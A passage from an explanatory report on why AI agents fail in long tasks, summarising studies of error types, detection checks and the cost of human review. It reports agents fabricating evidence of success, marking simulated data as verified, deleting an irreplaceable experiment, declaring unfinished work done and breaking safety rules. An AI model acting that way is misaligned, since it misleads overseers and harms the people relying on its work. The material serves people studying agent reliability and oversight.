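For each of the 95 runs, Wang and colleagues looked for the earliest error that led to the final failure, excluding errors the agents later repaired. Most of the runs were attempts by agent teams to answer research questions. Claude read each log from beginning to end and filled in a 38-field form, giving the exact step for each event.

| First error | Share of runs | What it might look like in the supplier job |
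|---|---|---|
| Wrong decision despite adequate information | 42% | Activating the supplier before the director approves the contract |
| Invented fact or result | 26% | Reporting a bank check that never took place |
| Misread or overlooked information | 11% | Copying the old account number from an email that also gives the new one |
| Garbled handover between agents | 8% | Passing on the wrong supplier's name |
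| Faulty tool or connection | 7% | A search that returns nothing although the supplier is on file |
| Defective instructions | 4% | A brief that leaves out the €50,000 limit |
| Problem in an outside system | 1% | A tax office website that is down |

No person filled in the same form, so it is unclear how often a human reader would agree with Claude. A partial check is possible for 88 of the runs, in which people had already marked the step whose correction would have prevented the failure. The first error Claude marked was within one step of theirs in 59% of these runs. When Claude marked an earlier step, the plan usually already contained the wrong assumption, and people had marked the later step that acted on it.

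### How long errors stay hidden

In those 88 runs, the first error came a median of 18% of the way through, and the faulty result appeared after another 67% of the run. In a 100-step job, that would put the error at about step 18 and the faulty result at about step 85.

These figures describe only failed runs, but Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) also studied successful ones in *Failure as a Process*. They examined 1,794 runs of coding agents on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line tasks, and two people checked every label in the failed runs. Agents repaired at least one error in 71% of the successful runs. Signs of trouble appeared about equally often in successful and failed runs, but agents responded to at least one in 92% of the successful runs and 37% of the failed ones.

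The failed runs had a median length of 27 steps. The decisive error came at about step 7, and its first visible sign came at about step 16. In one run, GPT-5 tried to enter a project folder at step 2. The command failed without an error message, so the agent built a whole website in the wrong folder and got no warning until step 23.

In Zhao and colleagues' study, the largest group of decisive errors, 31%, came from assumptions that the agent never checked. The models in that study date from 2025, but *Claw-Eval* (2026) found a similar pattern in general tasks, where the most common failure was acting on an assumption without reading the data supplied.

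Whether an agent recovers from a mistake depends heavily on the feedback it gets. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,518 runs in programming, computer use and science. After a first mistake, agents still completed the task in 30.5% of runs, and in 38.5% they never noticed the mistake. Programming agents often overlooked their errors but recovered because the software exposed them. Computer-use agents more often noticed that something was wrong but stayed stuck. A finance system that replies "record created" even when the account number is wrong would not expose the error to the agent.

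### Which checks reach which errors

Wang and colleagues also had Claude judge which checks could have detected each error and covered the part of the run it affected. Several checks could apply to one run.

| Check | Runs it could have reached |
|---|---|
| An independent judge that reads the evidence the agents didn't use | 74% |
| Goals, limits and permissions fixed before the run | 67% |
| Comparing beliefs with the actual records before acting | 43% |
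| A rule for stopping a stuck run | 40% |
| A recorded source for every stored fact | 38% |
| Automatic tests | 21% |

Nobody reran the tasks with these checks in place, so the percentages are estimates of what might help. They do show that different errors need different checks. Requiring a source was most often the most direct check, mainly because it would have blocked invented facts. In the supplier job, the agent would have to store the contract's page number with the bank account number.

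An independent judge ranks first because so many logs contained evidence that the agents ignored. In 41 of the 95 runs, the evidence was in an agent's context but no agent mentioned it. In another 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence but carried on. One checking agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

Going back to an earlier state would have been enough in only 35 runs. In 56, the error was in the plan, the instructions or the rule for stopping, so the agent would probably have repeated it. *OrchestraBench* (2026) found the same limit when it introduced faults into a chain of calculations. Three Claude models always recovered from a broken tool, but never from false information in their context or from acting too early. Retrying didn't help while the fault remained.

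Noticing a problem isn't enough to fix it, either. Something flagged a deviation in 31% of Wang and colleagues' runs, but no response fully removed the error. Typically, the agents changed their next action but kept the belief that had caused the error.

Today's AI judges would also miss many of the errors that the 74% figure suggests they could catch. Rahman and colleagues asked six leading models to find the first mistake in a finished run, and the best results were 26.8% in programming and 32.3% in computer use. Zhao and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read unfinished runs and judge which had already failed beyond repair. It caught 28.8% of the failed runs when it knew the task's requirements, and 18.2% when it knew only the task's name. A company that uses an AI reviewer should therefore give it the approval rules and the contract as well as the agent's log.

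Training can improve a judge. Rahman and colleagues trained a small model, Scout, to locate mistakes and used it to choose among several attempts at the same task. Success rose from 81.8% to 90.2% on Terminal-Bench, but only from 75.6% to 78% on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems. Because the method relies on repeated attempts, it suits work on copies rather than on live records.

A check of the final answer can miss two kinds of problem. One is damage done along the way, like the hidden side effects in the simulated companies. In a run that counted as solved, an agent freed disk space by deleting the only copy of an experiment that had been running for weeks. The other kind comes from the harness. In 26 of 58 runs by one of the teams, the model provider's content filter cut off the lead agent, and in 25 of those the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had written. People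 reading the logs had blamed a different agent for 21 of these failures.

### Do teams fail differently?

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan et al., 2025) contains the best-known classification of failures in teams of AI agents. Six experts read 150 logs without a list of expected failures and described what went wrong. Three of them then labeled small batches separately and revised the definitions until they agreed closely (κ = 0.88). They ended up with 14 types of failure in three categories. OpenAI's o1 model used the definitions to label 1,642 runs from seven systems. Its labels agreed fairly well with the experts' (κ = 0.77).

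| Category | Share of failures | Most common types |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44% | Repeating steps (15.7%), not recognizing that the task is complete (12.4%), ignoring the task's requirements (11.8%) |
| Poor coordination | 32% | Actions that don't match the agent's reasoning (13.2%), drifting off the task (7.4%) |
| Checking the result | 24% | Incorrect checks (9.1%), missing or incomplete checks (8.2%), stopping too early (6.2%) |

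Most of these failures can happen to one agent working alone. Withholding information from another agent and ignoring another agent's input, which require a team, together made up less than 3% of failures. Coordination problems may be more common than that, because a missing message can appear in the log as a repeated step or an unmet requirement.

The labels describe symptoms, so a company can't tell from them where to put a check. Wang and colleagues found incorrect checks in 44 of their runs, but the first errors in those runs were of five different kinds. In some runs the checker accepted an invented fact, and in others it correctly verified the answer to the wrong question.

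Checks also tend to be shallow. In Cemri and colleagues' study, one team of agents wrote a chess program that passed review because the code compiled, without being tested against the rules of chess. With the same model, adding a check of the overall goal raised that system's success by 15.6%, and clearer roles raised it by 9.4%.

The teams in that study ran on models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail*, Sebin, Jha and colleagues (2026) applied the same classification to 310 runs in which a single agent diagnosed IT problems. Failed runs by Gemini 3 Flash had an average of 2.6 types of failure, compared with 5.3 for the weaker GPT-OSS-120B. GPT-OSS-120B lost track of earlier parts of the conversation in 24% of runs, and Gemini never did. Incorrect checking was still the strongest predictor of failure across the three models tested.

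Some of the listed failures are harmless. More than 90% of successful runs by Kimi K2 contained repeated steps, and in IT work it makes sense to check twice whether a service has recovered. The classification also has gaps. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) collected problems that came up on GitHub as developers built and maintained agent systems, and 63% of them fit none of the 14 types.

### Out of time or stopped too soon

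Some failed runs stop unfinished and others end with a false claim of success, and the two kinds of failure need different remedies. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 46 long tasks, such as reproducing an experiment or repairing a data-processing program. Runs averaged 239 steps, 9.8 million tokens and 89 minutes, with a time limit of 90 minutes. A program grades each part of a task separately, and a run passes if it earns at least 95% of the credit. Grok 4.5 passed 28.3% of the tasks, and the average across all the models was 6.4%.

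Of 660 unsuccessful runs, 79% ran out of time, 19% stopped on their own, and the rest had technical faults. Only 14 runs were clearly false finishes, in which the agent stopped early after earning at least 75% of the credit. On one legal task, seven models stopped with 80 to 87% of the credit and about 20 minutes left.

The runs that timed out were far from finished, with average credit between 10% and 35% depending on the model. Even at 35%, an agent that kept up the same pace would need more than four hours to finish. A company could allow that much time, but the test doesn't show whether the agents would have finished. The researchers also adjusted the tasks until they were challenging for DeepSeek V4 Pro within 90 minutes, so the frequent timeouts partly result from the test's design.

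Failure to verify completion is much more common in *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026), which tests newer models on repairing live software within an hour. The best setup, with GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in 64% of runs. Agents made every change in the reference solution in 1,638 of about 3,000 runs, but 672 of those 1,638 failed. About half of the 672 failed only because the agent declared the job finished before the service had recovered, for example while a backlog was still clearing. In most of the others, the agent broke a safety rule, often by changing something again after fixing it.

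An agent should keep monitoring after a full fix but make no further changes. Agents that made no further changes passed 70% of the time, compared with 53% for those that did, although part of this gap may be because harder cases prompted more changes. In the eight setups with five levels of reasoning, extra reasoning raised success only slightly, from 39.2% at the lowest level to 43.8% at the highest, while the average cost of a run more than doubled.

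Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* also warns that the model sometimes stops partway through a long task. It may list the unfinished work, offer to carry on, or give up at a minor obstacle such as a timeout. This happens more when the effort setting, which controls how much the model thinks, is low or medium. Anthropic suggests adding an instruction to finish all the requested work.

If an agent lists the work it hasn't finished, a clerk can tell it to continue. False reports are more dangerous. In 26% of the failed runs that Zhao and colleagues studied, the agent fabricated evidence to support a claim of success, usually once it could no longer recover.

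### When delegation saves time

Suppose a task takes a person 120 minutes, reviewing an agent's version takes 30, and the agent succeeds 70% of the time. These figures are illustrative. If the reviewer catches every failure and a person then redoes the task from the beginning, the average human time is:

30 + 0.3 × 120 = 66 minutes

Delegation saves 54 minutes per task. It saves time if the agent's success rate is higher than the review time divided by the time the task takes a person. With a 30-minute review and a 120-minute task, that threshold is 25%. If the review took 90 minutes, the agent would have to succeed more than 75% of the time.

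| Agent's success rate | 10-minute review | 30-minute review | 60-minute review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70 minutes | 90 minutes | 120 minutes |
| 70% | 46 minutes | 66 minutes | 96 minutes |
| 90% | 22 minutes | 42 minutes | 72 minutes |

As agents improve, review takes up a growing share of the remaining work. With a 30-minute review and a 90% success rate, checking takes 30 of the 42 minutes that remain. Making results easier to check, for instance by having the agent list every record it changed, may then save more time than a better model.

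If the reviewer misses one failure in five, people redo only 24% of the tasks, and the average time falls by seven minutes to about 59. But 6% of all results are now wrong and accepted. If each of these takes more than two hours to correct later, the company loses more time than it saved. If each takes more than 17 hours, it would have been faster to have people do the whole job, assuming they make no mistakes. Correcting a payment to the wrong bank account could easily take that long.

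The same arithmetic shows when a company could skip review. At a 90% success rate, perfect review and rework take 42 minutes per task, while skipping them leaves one result in ten wrong. Skipping them is worthwhile if the average harm from a wrong result is equivalent to less than seven hours of work. At a 99% success rate, the limit is 52 hours. It therefore makes sense to stop reviewing low-stakes, reversible work first and to keep checking bank details even when the agent is rarely wrong.

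The actual time can be shorter or longer than estimated. A clerk may need only five minutes to correct one field in an otherwise good record, but if an agent has created duplicates or sent emails, fixing the failed attempt can take longer than the original task. Reviewers also reject some good work. If they reject one good result in ten, the average time rises by about eight minutes.

### What companies allow

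Some companies already let agents make changes without a person approving each one. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports on two surveys by the technology news site VentureBeat about changes to code or systems in live use. Among companies that use autonomous agents, the share that allowed some of these changes with only automated checks, or were preparing to within a year, fell from 75% in July 2026 to 56% in August.

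The 56% includes 24% that were still preparing to allow such changes. Only 32% already allowed them, and only for particular low-risk agents or changes. Another 42% expected to keep human review for the foreseeable future, up from 20% in July.

This drop may not reflect a change of mind across the economy. The August survey had 140 respondents, including some whose companies don't use autonomous agents. Both surveys relied on volunteers from VentureBeat's readers and panel members, and the respondents were separate groups. More of the August respondents had the final say on buying AI, but the drop also appeared among those decision-makers, from 88% to 61%. Reported use of OpenAI's own evaluation tools rose from 31% to 59% in the same month. Companies rarely adopt software that quickly, which suggests the two groups also differed in other ways.

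The August survey also found that, among companies that test agents before release, 61% had seen at least one agent or AI feature pass the tests and then cause a failure that affected customers in the past year. That is a good reason to distrust a clean test result. But the figure doesn't measure how often agents fail, because a company with one bad result in a million counts the same as a company with one in ten.

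Field studies would be more useful if they followed the same companies over time and recorded how many changes agents made, how many a person reviewed, and how many went wrong. The experiments in which Anthropic and Andon Labs had agents run real shops come closer, but there are only a few of them, AI companies ran them, and people watched them closely.

The manufacturer can measure most of what it needs using its own work. It can time its reviewers, count how often they send work back, and add records with known errors to see how many they catch. These errors should resemble the ones agents make. A valid number from an old contract is a much better test than an empty account field, which is easy to spot.
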